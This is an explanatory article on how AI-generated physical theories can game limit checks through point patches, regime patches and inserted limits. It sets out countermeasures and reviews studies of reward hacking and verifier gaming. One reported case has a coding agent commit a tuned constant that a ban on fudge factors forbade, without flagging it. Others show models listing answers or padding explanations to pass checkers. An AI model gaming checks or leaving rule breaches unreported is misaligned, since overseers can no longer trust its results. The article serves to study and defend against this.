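# How an AI-generated theory can game checks against known limits, and how to prevent it

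## Limit checks and the ways a theory can pass them without earning it

A limit check tests whether a new scientific theory reproduces an established result under the conditions where that result holds. Physicists also call it a correspondence check. Special relativity passes one because its equations give almost exactly the same numbers as Newton's mechanics for bodies that move slowly compared with light. Quantum theory has to do the same for large objects, and a future theory of quantum gravity will have to recover general relativity wherever general relativity works.

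AI systems can now propose formulas and theories, and limit checks are an obvious way to test them. The person or program testing a proposal (the checker) often cannot follow how the AI system (the generator) arrived at it, but can still compare it with known physics. However, developers can also train a generator on the same checks, or let it search until it passes them. The generator may then fix its theory only under the conditions that the checks test, so that the theory passes but is wrong nearly everywhere else.

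### Newton as the low-speed limit of relativity

In Newton's mechanics a body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv. In special relativity the momentum is γmv, where the Lorentz factor γ equals 1/√(1 − (v/c)²) and c is the speed of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the standard comparison, which expands γ as a series:

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

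As v/c shrinks, the terms after the first in the series for relativistic momentum become negligible, and its value approaches the Newtonian momentum. The two differ by 15% at half the speed of light and by 0.5% at a tenth of it.

The control parameter is the quantity that the physicist takes to an extreme, here v/c. The limit is the result the theory approaches as the control parameter goes to that extreme. A regime is a range of conditions in which an established result holds to a stated accuracy. For example, Newtonian momentum holds to within 1% for speeds below about 14% of the speed of light. Without a stated accuracy, a regime has no definite boundary, and two people can disagree about whether a theory passed.

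Textbooks often describe the same limit as "letting c go to infinity". Rosaler, in *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation*, objects that c is a constant of nature, whereas v/c varies from one body to another. Letting c go to infinity can also produce nonsense. In E = pc, which relates the energy and momentum of light, it gives an infinite energy instead of a Newtonian result.

The outcome of a limit check can depend on the choice of control parameter, even among sensible candidates. *The correspondence principle revisited* (Liboff, 1984) compares two textbook routes from quantum to classical physics. One raises the quantum number n, which labels the energy levels, without bound, and the other lets Planck's constant h go to zero. The routes are not always equivalent. For a particle in a box and for a rigid rotator, letting h go to zero recovers the classical frequencies, but raising n does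 not. Requiring a theory to "reduce to classical physics" is therefore not a check until someone specifies the control parameter.

### Bohr's principle and the general demand

Many physicists call the general demand that new theories recover old ones "the correspondence principle" and credit it to Niels Bohr, but Bohr meant something narrower. In his 1913 theory of the atom, an electron occupies one of a series of stationary states, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and emits light only when it jumps from one state to another. In classical physics, the orbiting electron would instead radiate at the frequency of its orbit and at whole multiples of that frequency, the harmonics. Bohr found several links between these two pictures. For large n only, the frequency of the light from a two-level jump approaches that of the second harmonic, and likewise for other jumps. For every n, a jump of a given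 number of levels can happen only if the classical orbit contains the harmonic with that number. If the orbit contains only the first and third harmonics, for example, an electron in state 100 can jump to state 99 or 97 but never to 98.

Scholars still disagree about which of these links Bohr meant by his principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, they agree that he did not mean a general requirement to recover classical predictions. When his colleague Léon Rosenfeld suggested that he did, Bohr protested that this "is not at all a principle" and called it "an obvious requirement for the theory".

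The broad reading came from others. Max Born's 1933 textbook already attached Bohr's name to it, and in 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post extended it to science as a whole. Limit checks descend from Post's General Correspondence Principle, which requires a new theory to explain its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into the predecessor under the conditions where tests have confirmed it.

The philosopher Robert Rynasiewicz, who followed correspondence arguments through the 1920s, sorts them by the role they play: theorem, adequacy constraint, inductive hypothesis or heuristic. A limit check treats correspondence as an adequacy constraint, a requirement that the finished theory must meet. Physicists have just as often treated it as a heuristic, a guide for building the theory. Using correspondence as a heuristic weakens it as a check, because a theory built to reproduce the old result will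 agree with it whatever else is wrong. The agreement is then very weak evidence that the theory is right.

### Why passing is necessary at most

Limit checks appeal to checkers because they need only the old theory, the new theory's prediction and some arithmetic, and they draw on all the experiments that support the old result. *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity* (Crowther, 2017) describes physicists in a similar position. A theory of quantum gravity has no new data to explain and applies under extreme conditions, so its link to established physics may be its surest contact with observation. Physicists have counted such links in a theory's favour in easier cases too. For example, Maxwell's electromagnetic theory won acceptance partly because it recovered the predictions of the older theory of optics.

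A theory that fails a well-posed limit check contradicts measurements, which is normally reason enough to reject it. A well-posed check requires the new theory to preserve the old theory's measured successes, but not its equations. For example, gravity weakens slightly with height in Newton's theory, which contradicts Galileo's law that falling bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate, but physicists don't count this as a failure of Newton's theory.

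Post himself raised a harder case. He thought that quantum mechanics does not reduce to classical mechanics as his principle requires, and he blamed quantum mechanics for it. Hans Radder disagreed about that example, but his *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle* (1991) still concludes that the principle needs qualification and a more limited scope. If Post was right about the physics, a strict checker in the 1920s would have rejected quantum mechanics, one of the century's most successful theories. So passing a limit check is at most a necessary condition for accepting a theory, and only when the checker has chosen the limit well.

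*The Relation Between Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2018) defines agreement between two theories as a difference in their predictions smaller than some acceptable error, and adds that a mathematical limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement in this sense. A limit guarantees only that the predictions converge as the control parameter approaches its limiting value. They may still differ by more than the acceptable error for every system that anyone can measure. Rosaler makes the related point that two theories can agree in one domain and diverge substantially outside it.

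Replacing γ with γ² in the relativistic momentum formula gives a wrong formula that still passes the Newtonian limit check. Like γ, γ² goes to 1 at low speed and grows without bound near the speed of light. But at half the speed of light, the new formula gives a momentum 15% too high.

### Three laws for thermal radiation

A second example, the light that a hot body gives off, has an established result at each end and a gap between them. Let x be the energy of one photon divided by kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This x is the control parameter. Leaving out a constant factor, the intensity of the radiation follows x² when x is small (the Rayleigh–Jeans law of classical physics) and x³e^(−x) when x is large (Wien's law). Suppose the checker knows these two results and nothing about the middle, and receives three candidate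 laws:

- Planck's law, x³/(e^x − 1), which is correct (Planck first found it by fitting and derived it afterwards)
- a smooth interpolation, x²(1 + x)e^(−x)
- a conditional law, which is x² below x = 0.1 and x³e^(−x) above

All three formulas match both limits. When x is small, e^x − 1 is close to x, so Planck's law becomes x³/x, or x². The interpolation also becomes x², because 1 + x and e^(−x) both approach 1. When x is large, the −1 in Planck's law is negligible next to e^x, and 1 + x is nearly x, so both formulas become Wien's law. The conditional law matches because it consists of the two known results.

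| x | Planck's law | Smooth interpolation | Conditional law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00244 | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.0065 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.0454 | 0.0499 | 0.0454 |

At x = 2 the interpolation is 30% too high and the conditional law is 14% too low, so the conditional law does better despite being cruder. At x = 0.2 the interpolation is off by only 9%, while the conditional law is too low by a factor of more than five. If a checker has only one measurement in the middle, which false law ranks higher depends on where that measurement is taken. Anyone who plotted the curves would notice that the conditional law drops by a factor of eleven as x crosses 0.1, while the interpolation has no such jump.

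At x = 0.05, the low end of the table, Planck's law lies 2.5% below x², the interpolation lies 0.1% below it, and the conditional law matches it exactly. A checker who ranked theories by closeness to the known result at that point would rank the true law last. At the high end, the interpolation exceeds Wien's law by a fraction 1/x, which is still 10% at x = 10 and falls to 1% only at x = 100, where there is practically no light to measure. The interpolation would pass a check "as x goes to infinity" but fail one at x = 10 with a tolerance of 5%, so the scoring rule matters as much as the choice of limit.

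### Patches

A patch is a part of a theory that serves only to make the theory pass a check. Patches differ in scope and in where they appear in the theory.

A point patch gives the right result only at or near the tested values. Suppose the checker always tests the low end at x = 0.01, and the generator has only Wien's law, whose prediction is far too small there. The generator can add a narrow bump, x² · exp(−((x − 0.01)/0.001)²). At x = 0.01 the total agrees with x² to about 1%. At x = 0.02 the bump has vanished and the prediction is too low by a factor of about fifty.

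A regime patch gives the right result throughout the established regimes but nothing reliable outside them. The conditional law is an example. A checker can test it at a thousand values below x = 0.1 and find no departure from x², because the law is exactly x² in that range. A smoother example is the interpolation, which equals Wien's law plus an extra term, x²e^(−x). If the generator's only reason for that term is to raise the result at small x, the term is a regime patch too.

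An inserted limit is one that holds because the generator assumed it, tuned a constant to obtain it or defined a quantity to guarantee it. It is harder to see because it enters during the derivation, and the final formula may look natural. For example, the generator might derive x² · g(x), where nothing in the theory fixes the function g, and then choose a g equal to 1 at x = 0 "for consistency with the classical law". Recovering the classical limit then doesn't support the theory, because g was chosen to produce it. An emergent limit, by contrast, follows from assumptions the theory needs for other reasons.

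A formula with an inserted limit can still be true. For example, g(x) = x/(e^x − 1) satisfies the condition and yields Planck's law. But the derivation can no longer claim to explain the classical limit. Ernest Nagel's account of reduction has a version of this problem. In his account, the old theory follows logically from the new theory plus auxiliary assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intertheory relations records a standing criticism that the account is too liberal because Nagel put no restrictions on those assumptions. A generator that can choose its assumptions freely can deduce nearly any limit.

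Point patches and regime patches share a general form:

T(x) = w(x) · K(x) + (1 − w(x)) · N(x)

Here T is the theory as the checker receives it, K is the known result, N is whatever the generator would otherwise predict, and w is a weight that is close to 1 in the checked region and close to 0 elsewhere. If there are several checked regions, each has its own weight. A narrow w makes a point patch and a wide w makes a regime patch. In the conditional law, K is x², N is Wien's law, and w switches from 1 to 0 at x = 0.1. An inserted limit has the same effect but enters earlier, through a free constant or function in the derivation. T passes whatever N is, so the pass gives no information about N, which covers the conditions the new theory was wanted for.

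Any law with the right limits, including Planck's, can be written in this form by solving the equation for w, so the form alone doesn't show that a theory has gamed the checks. That conclusion is justified only if the weight has no role in the theory beyond making it match the limits, and judging that requires more than a list of passed checks.

### Two kinds of generator

Nothing described so far requires a generator that intends to mislead anyone. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. An optimizing generator produces patches in the same way, because training or search selects whatever passes. A deceptive generator models the checker and presents a theory as sound even though it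 internally represents that theory as wrong or unsupported. Both could produce the same formula, but they differ when the checker changes the tests, because an optimizing generator has its patches where it was rewarded in the past, while a deceptive generator can place them where it expects the next test.

### Countermeasures and their targets

The table pairs the five main countermeasures with the patches they are meant to catch, though a countermeasure can miss its intended patch.

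| Countermeasure | What the checker does | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the checks | Keeps some limit checks out of the generator's instructions and its reward (withheld checks) | Point patches; also regime patches, if a withheld check falls in a regime that the generator did not cover |
| Keeping the generator ignorant of the limits | Removes the known results from what the generator can learn or look up | Regime patches and inserted limits, which both need the known result as an ingredient |
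| Probing at random | Tests the theory at conditions drawn from a continuous range | Point patches; regime patches only where the checker has a trustworthy answer outside the established regimes |
| Measuring description length | Counts the bits needed to write down the theory and the data it leaves unexplained | Point and regime patches that need extra terms; weak against short ones, such as the smooth interpolation |
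| Requiring the limit to follow from the theory's own assumptions | Traces the derivation and gives credit only for emergent limits | Inserted limits; also point and regime patches, which have no derivation to show |

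## Evidence that AI systems pass checks without the right mechanism

AI systems do patch their work to pass checks, but the evidence comes from cosmology software, logic puzzles, explanations of access decisions and short programs. None of the studies below rewarded a generator for passing limit checks on a new theory, so this evidence is indirect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers in language-model training. These checkers mark maths answers, run programs, verify proofs or grade text. The survey mentions no limit checks on theories, though an experiment outside its scope may have used them.

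### A constant that matched nothing in the theory

The closest case to a patched theory comes from cosmology. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 57 sessions over 12 days while it built a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program had to match an established one, CLASS-PT, to about 1% on nine spectra, which are curves that show how strong clustering is at each length scale. Nguyen also banned "fudge factors", multipliers tuned to make a test pass.

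The agent fixed ten of the fifteen documented problems by itself. Most of these were slips, such as a wrong unit or a matrix stored in the wrong order, that produced a clear test error the agent could trace to a line of code.

After 24 sessions three of the nine spectra passed. The other six describe clustering as surveys observe it, where the galaxies' own motions distort their apparent distances, and their errors ranged from 8% to 86%. The cause was an assumption built into the code. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the clustering of galaxies, and later motions of matter smeared it. The agent's code smeared the ripple equally in all directions, but in survey data the amount depends on direction:

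Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²]σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and σ_v and σ_BAO set the size of the smearing. Setting f to zero removes every term that contains μ, so the smearing is equal in all directions. The agent's assumption was therefore harmless for the three spectra that exclude galaxy motions, and it would have passed a check confined to that limit.

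The agent spent the next 33 sessions tuning coefficients inside this structure. Each change improved one spectrum and made another worse. When Nguyen asked it, in general terms, to reconsider whether the structure could represent the physics, the agent reaffirmed its design, even though it had already mapped the part of CLASS-PT that handles direction-dependent smearing. It returned to that part only after Nguyen named the effect. It then rebuilt the calculation in a single session, which cut the errors to between 1% and 2%.

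The tests kept failing in those 33 sessions because no set of coefficients could satisfy all six spectra at once, so tuning couldn't hide the wrong structure. Tuning might have hidden it if Nguyen had tested only one of the six.

The patch came next. Two spectra still missed the 1% target, and the agent traced the error to this formula:

P(k) = P_nw(k) + e^(−Σ²k²)(1 + Σ²k²)P_w(k)

P_nw is the smooth part of the spectrum, P_w is the ripple, and k is the wavenumber, which is larger at smaller length scales. The agent added an adjustable constant α to the correction term, tried values from 0 to 1, and chose 0.27, which brought the worst error across all nine spectra below 1%. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change. But α does not appear in CLASS-PT, and no derivation produces it.

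This patch gave acceptable results at hundreds of values of k, but the agent had fitted it at only one set of cosmological parameters and one redshift (one epoch of cosmic history). A checker would have learned nothing new about it by testing more values of k.

The agent did not report α as a breach of the rule against fudge factors because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The calculation does contain legitimate free parameters, each of which accounts for a specific physical effect, so a ban on tuned constants is too vague to enforce unless the checker asks what each constant stands for. When Nguyen asked that about α, the agent confirmed that α came from neither the theory nor the reference program. Three lines of code implementing the direction-dependent formula then replaced α, which had been in place for 50 minutes. All nine spectra passed with no tuned constant.

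Nguyen credits a second test with exposing the patch. Setting α to zero pushed some errors above 1%. That result shows that the pass depended on α, but it doesn't show that α was a patch, since removing a real term also spoils the fit. For example, deleting the −1 from Planck's law ruins its low-frequency limit. The question about α's origin was also needed to identify it as a patch.

Tests at other cosmological parameters had run since the start of the project but did not catch α. Nguyen argues that α would give wrong predictions for any other cosmology, but doesn't report a measured error for any of them. The paper covers a single case, and Nguyen both supervised the agent and classified the problems. The session transcripts no longer existed by the time of the audit, so the record of who proposed each fix is based partly on memory. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the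 case doesn't provide evidence of how often a supervisor's physical intuition would have been worse than the agent's own approach.

### Fixes that worked by coincidence

Lewis (2026), in *CAMB 2*, makes the same observation about a larger project. CAMB is a standard program for predicting the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. AI agents wrote nearly all the new code in its second version under human supervision. Their main checker compared CAMB at its default settings with a slower, more precise run of the same program, across more than a hundred configurations. The two had to agree to about 0.1% over the most important ranges.

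According to Lewis, the agents were good at finding a small change that made a failed test pass, but much less reliable at finding the right change. Some patches met the tolerances through numerical coincidence, with no physical mechanism behind them. Lewis gives no count of these patches and no worked example, so the account is evidence that they occur, but not of how common they are.

The project already used three agents to guard against such patches. One reproduced the failure, another wrote the fix, and a third, with read-only access to the code, audited the fix for scope and physical motivation. Humans still had to reject fixes that passed without a sound physical basis, sometimes over several rounds. Review by another AI system therefore cannot fully replace review by a person who can judge the mechanism.

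CAMB also shows why a checker shouldn't treat every switch between formulas as a patch. The program uses a simplified treatment of the early universe while light and matter scatter off each other rapidly, and changes to the full equations when the scattering slows. This switch has the same form as the conditional law for thermal radiation, but physicists derived the simplified treatment from the full equations and know why it fails where it does. Lewis's rule for new fixes follows the same reasoning. A fix must cover the measured extent of the problem and switch on according to the variable that governs the problem.

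### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Controlled experiments can show whether the checker causes this behaviour. Most of them concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models. A program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary checker applies the model's rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the given labels.

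A model can pass this checker by listing the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on) instead of giving a rule. Some models made the list look like a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it contains any of several named cars, one from each eastbound train. Both versions are point patches, since they are correct for the tested trains but useless for any others.

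Isomorphic perturbation testing detects such lists. It renames every train and car, keeps their colours, lengths and other attributes, and checks the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train now has that name. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original puzzle but fails the renamed one, so the test needs only the model's output, not its reasoning.

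| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Shortcuts in the 250 hardest | Hardest puzzles solved after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and properly solved only 3% of the 250. The ordinary checker would have passed it on about 77% of these puzzles and GPT-5 on about 50%, ranking the weaker model well above the stronger one.

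Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of the eight models that, as far as they know, lacked this training took shortcuts, including several that failed nearly every hard puzzle. But the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo 3, whose training is public, had this training in both tested sizes and took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took 13. GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect one model.

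Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renamed puzzles as the checker. In the first run, the scores on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second run showed almost no gap. The runs differed only in the checker, but with one run of each, the experiment can't show how much the gap varies by chance.

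Renaming catches only patches that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of colours, lengths and loads, and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass the renamed puzzle too, although it is still a list. Changing units is a similar test in physics, since a correct theory gives the same predictions in metres as in feet. A patch written in terms of a dimensionless control parameter such as v/c would also pass that test.

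### Padding an explanation

Most checkers of scientific work never have the complete right answer to compare with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where that answer is known. An access policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and any earlier violations. Each policy covers 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features determined each decision. A small language model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible, and its true score was high if it cited those features and left out the others.

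The researchers then trained copies of the model with deliberately faulty checkers and tracked the true score throughout. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen. Two values in the table come from two separate runs.

| What the checker rewarded | True score after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838 and 0.905 | Better explanations |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | Padding |
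| Whether the answer included the relevant features | 0.692 | Padding |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 | Almost no learning |
| The true score, with 15% of features misread at random | 0.678 and 0.648 | Worse explanations, no padding |
| The true score under a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | No measurable harm |
| The true score, with another language model reading the answers | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

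The second checker in the table has a weakness in that citing more features never lowers the reward. If three features settle a decision, those three plus five irrelevant ones settle it too. The model's answers grew accordingly, and one late explanation cited eight features where three were enough. By the end of the first of the two runs, the reward from this checker was 0.940, while the true score had dropped to 0.667.

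Limit checks usually have the same weakness, because they give a theory credit for each limit it recovers but don't penalise the extra terms and assumptions that made the recovery possible. If the result carries over, rewarding a generator only for recovered limits would favour theories with more and more of these additions.

The language model that checked the answers scored them too generously at the start, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the trained model to exploit this. The generous scoring did no measurable harm in their one run, because the checker still ranked better explanations above worse ones most of the time. They could estimate how reliably a checker ranked explanations before training by counting how often it preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. The checker that rewarded sufficient features did so 21% of the time, and the one that looked only at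 the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The researchers repeated the work with different software and a second model. In all ten new runs, training on sufficiency produced a lower true score than training on the exact score, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. But the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for why it was smaller. So the direction of the effect is fairly secure for small models on this task, but its size is still uncertain.

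On 14 real access policies, the padded model got the highest overall score of any version, 0.779, because citing nearly everything happens to raise the score on those policies. Its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, tied for the lowest. A checker who switched to fresh tests but looked only at the overall score would have picked the padded model as the best.

### A leaky checker that did little harm

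*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports much less damage from a checker with natural faults. MBPP is a collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each. A later project added roughly a hundred tests per task, and these reject some programs that the original tests accept. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests to reward some copies and the extra tests to reward the others. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the copies on other tasks.

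Copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other copies, but finished only 0.20 points behind them on the other tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap of up to 1.5 points as harmless, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Both sets improved on the starting model, so the small gap does not come from both failing to learn.

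Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged 48% of them wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 training steps, or in a longer run of 800, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The leaky tests seem to have accepted errors the model was already making, without teaching it to make more. Two other model families of similar size gave broadly the same result. All the models were small, and Zhang makes no claims about larger ones.

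In their survey, Gupta and Joshi attribute the contrast to the kind of error a checker makes, which they say matters more than how often it errs. A false pass becomes dangerous when the model can produce the output that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that output. They cite arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

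In Zhang's tasks, each weak test let through different wrong programs, so no single trick worked on every task. In the most common group of false passes, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. Listing the trains or padding an explanation, however, works on every task of its kind. A patch for limit checks seems more like those two tricks, because a generator that knows the established result and the tested conditions can attach the result to almost any theory. This comparison is an inference, and its weak point is how often a generator would try such a patch before training, since training can't reinforce a patch that the generator never tries. Nguyen's agent tried one without reward training on that project, but that is only one example from one agent.

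### Newer models and missing physics

Some recent AI models can notice when a physical model is wrong. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes SciResearch-Eval, a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An AI agent receives a sample of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment and a simulator of heat flow. It can design four more experiments, and must then report three thermal properties, each with a 95% interval, and predict a measurement it is not allowed to make.

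The agent has no guarantee that the simulator is reliable. In some cases the simulator leaves out something real, such as a glued joint in the sample, heat escaping through the sides, or conductivity that changes with temperature. In others it is too coarse, or it is adequate but the data contain little information about the properties. An agent that only tunes the properties until the simulator matches the data can therefore fit the data well with wrong values, much as Nguyen's agent did with α.

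When the simulator lacked real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting, and older models and open-weight models were never reliable. According to Clark, the successful models measured where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on those conditions. He gives no scores in his summary. He also co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, though the benchmark comes from the laboratory.

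These results weaken any claim that AI systems can't detect a flaw behind a good fit. Nguyen's project dates from April 2026, and the GPT-5 models that took shortcuts on the train puzzles are older. The incentives in the benchmark also differ from those in the training experiments. The benchmark scores the agent's intervals against the true values, so an agent does better by noticing the flaw and widening its intervals or changing its experiments. A generator rewarded for passing limit checks would score better by patching the flaw, and the benchmark does not test what a capable model does under that incentive. Nguyen's agent made a patch even though it was able to recognise one. It correctly answered that α had no source in the theory, but only after it had committed the change and Nguyen had asked.

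## Writing the checks: which limits, how accurately, scored how

The wording of a limit check determines how easily a generator can pass it by patching a theory, and whether a correct theory can fail it. A complete check has six parts. The table lists them for the low-frequency end of thermal radiation, where x is again the energy of one photon divided by kT.

| What the checker states | Low-frequency radiation check |
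|---|---|
| Established result | Intensity proportional to x² (the Rayleigh–Jeans law) |
| Regime | x up to 0.02, where the law holds to within 1% |
| Control parameter | x, going to zero |
| What stays fixed | Temperature |
| Tolerance | 1% of the established value |
| Order to match | The leading term x², or also the first correction to it |

Temperature is on the list because x can shrink in two ways. The intensity falls as x² if the frequency falls at fixed temperature, but grows as 1/x if the temperature rises at fixed frequency. Planck's law gives both results, but a checker who expected x² in the second case would reject the law.

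The tolerance has to allow the true law to differ from the old one. Planck's law lies below x² by a fraction of about x/2, so it stays within 1% only up to x = 0.02. A 1% tolerance at x = 0.05 would fail Planck's law and pass both of its false rivals. Every theory within the tolerance should get the same score, since the true law is not the one closest to x².

### How many terms to match

Near x = 0, each of the three candidate laws equals x² times a series:

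- Planck's law: x²(1 − x/2 + x²/12 − …)
- the smooth interpolation: x²(1 − x²/2 + x³/3 − …)
- the conditional law: x² exactly

Only Planck's law has a correction proportional to x. To test for it, the checker divides the prediction by x², subtracts 1, divides by x, and finds the value the result approaches as x shrinks. At x = 0.01 the result is −0.499 for Planck's law, −0.005 for the interpolation and 0 for the conditional law. The same method catches the false momentum formula with γ² in place of γ, because its first correction is (v/c)², twice the correct ½(v/c)².

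But the older theory may supply only the leading term. The Rayleigh–Jeans law comes from classical physics, which can't predict the −x/2 correction because x contains Planck's constant and classical physics doesn't. The checker has to get the correction from measurements of how the old law begins to fail, or from a better theory that already covers those conditions. At x = 0.2, Planck's law is about 10% below x² and the interpolation about 2% below, so even a rough measurement would distinguish them. Checkers of new theories of gravity have an easier task, because general relativity supplies corrections to Newton's law and astronomers have measured several of them.

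If the first correction is known, a generator can build that in too. The formula x²(1 + 3x/2 + x²)e^(−x)/(1 + x) has the right leading term at both ends and the right first correction at small x, −x/2, but it is still 15% too high at x = 2, half the error of the simpler interpolation.

### Limits with no useful series, and limits that depend on the route

Matching more terms of a series doesn't always help. At high frequencies the series is in powers of 1/x, where x = hν/kT, and Planck's law exceeds Wien's law by a fraction of about e^(−x). That fraction shrinks faster than any power of 1/x, so every correction in the series is zero. A check that required a nonzero first correction in this limit would wrongly reject Planck's law.

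A patch can exploit the same property. If the weight w in the general form of a patch is 1 − e^(−1/x), the patched theory matches the known result near x = 0 to every order, so checking more orders can't rule it out. Yet at x = 1 the generator's other prediction has more than a third of the weight.

Some limits have two control parameters, and the result depends on which one goes to its extreme first. For example, a theory might predict that the swing of a pendulum with slight friction shrinks with time t as e^(−kt), where k measures the friction. If k goes to zero at a fixed time, the theory recovers the established result for a frictionless pendulum, a swing that never shrinks. If t goes to infinity first, the swing shrinks to zero for every k above zero and remains zero when k then goes to zero, so the theory fails the check even though it is correct. The real control parameter is the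 product kt, and a check that requires kt to be small avoids the problem.

### Using limits to steer a search

Developers can also apply limits while the generator is searching. A filter discards every candidate that fails, a penalty lowers a failing candidate's score, and a reward trains the generator to produce passing candidates more often. Developers can also build the limit into the form of the candidates, so that none can fail. Most experience with these methods comes from symbolic regression, the automatic search for formulas that fit data.

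*Neural-Guided Symbolic Regression with Asymptotic Constraints* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that searched for formulas made from x, 1 and the four arithmetic operations. The system received five data points between x = 1.2 and x = 2.8, plus the target formula's leading powers at zero and infinity. For example, 2x² + 5x has leading power 2 at infinity. The system did not use the leading coefficients or any later terms. A neural network took the two powers as input and suggested each next piece of the formula, which steered the search towards the right form but did not guarantee it.

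The errors in this table are medians for the targets that no method solved.

| Search method | Targets solved | Error at the data points | Error between x = 5 and x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, data only | 13% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Evolutionary search, limits added to the score | 23% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Network-guided search | 71% | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Adding the limits to the evolutionary search's score doubled its error on the data but more than halved its error outside the data. The network had also trained on 28,837 formulas of the same kind, so the rise from 23% to 71% is not due to the limits alone.

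A formula can have the right leading powers at small and large x and still lack other terms. In one test, the target was 1/x + x + (x − 1)², which equals x² − x + 1 + 1/x. Given only the data, the evolutionary search returned 2x. Given the limits as well, it returned 1/x + x², which lacks the −x and the 1. Its error on the data was higher than that of 2x (1.15 against 0.52), but its error outside the data was lower (6.2 against 34.8). A check on the second term at large x would have caught the missing −x.

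### Physical limits on adsorption laws

*Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (Fox, Tran and colleagues, 2023) checked limits while searching for formulas to fit real measurements. The measurements were of adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a surface, and the target laws give the amount adsorbed at each pressure. The search used three constraints from thermodynamics. The amount adsorbed must go to zero as the pressure does, its slope at zero pressure must be finite, and it must never fall as the pressure rises. Algebra software checked each candidate formula symbolically, which made the search about ten times slower. If the software ran out of time, the candidate counted as failing.

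A hard filter severely hampered the search, because good formulas often evolve from intermediate ones that fail. Fox and colleagues therefore used penalties in two programs. PySR evolves a population of formulas by random mutation, and here it multiplied a formula's error by a penalty for each failure. The Bayesian program samples formulas according to their probability, and failures of the first two constraints lowered a formula's prior probability. The table gives the share of generated formulas that met the first constraint.

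| Data | PySR, without and with penalties | Bayesian program, without and with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen on mica | 2.2%, 10% | 37%, 72% |
| Methane on mica | 4.1%, 5.7% | 33%, 59% |
| Isobutane in silicalite | 3.4%, 5.5% | 24%, 36% |
| Nitrogen on an iron catalyst | 6.2%, 4.7% | 16%, 85% |

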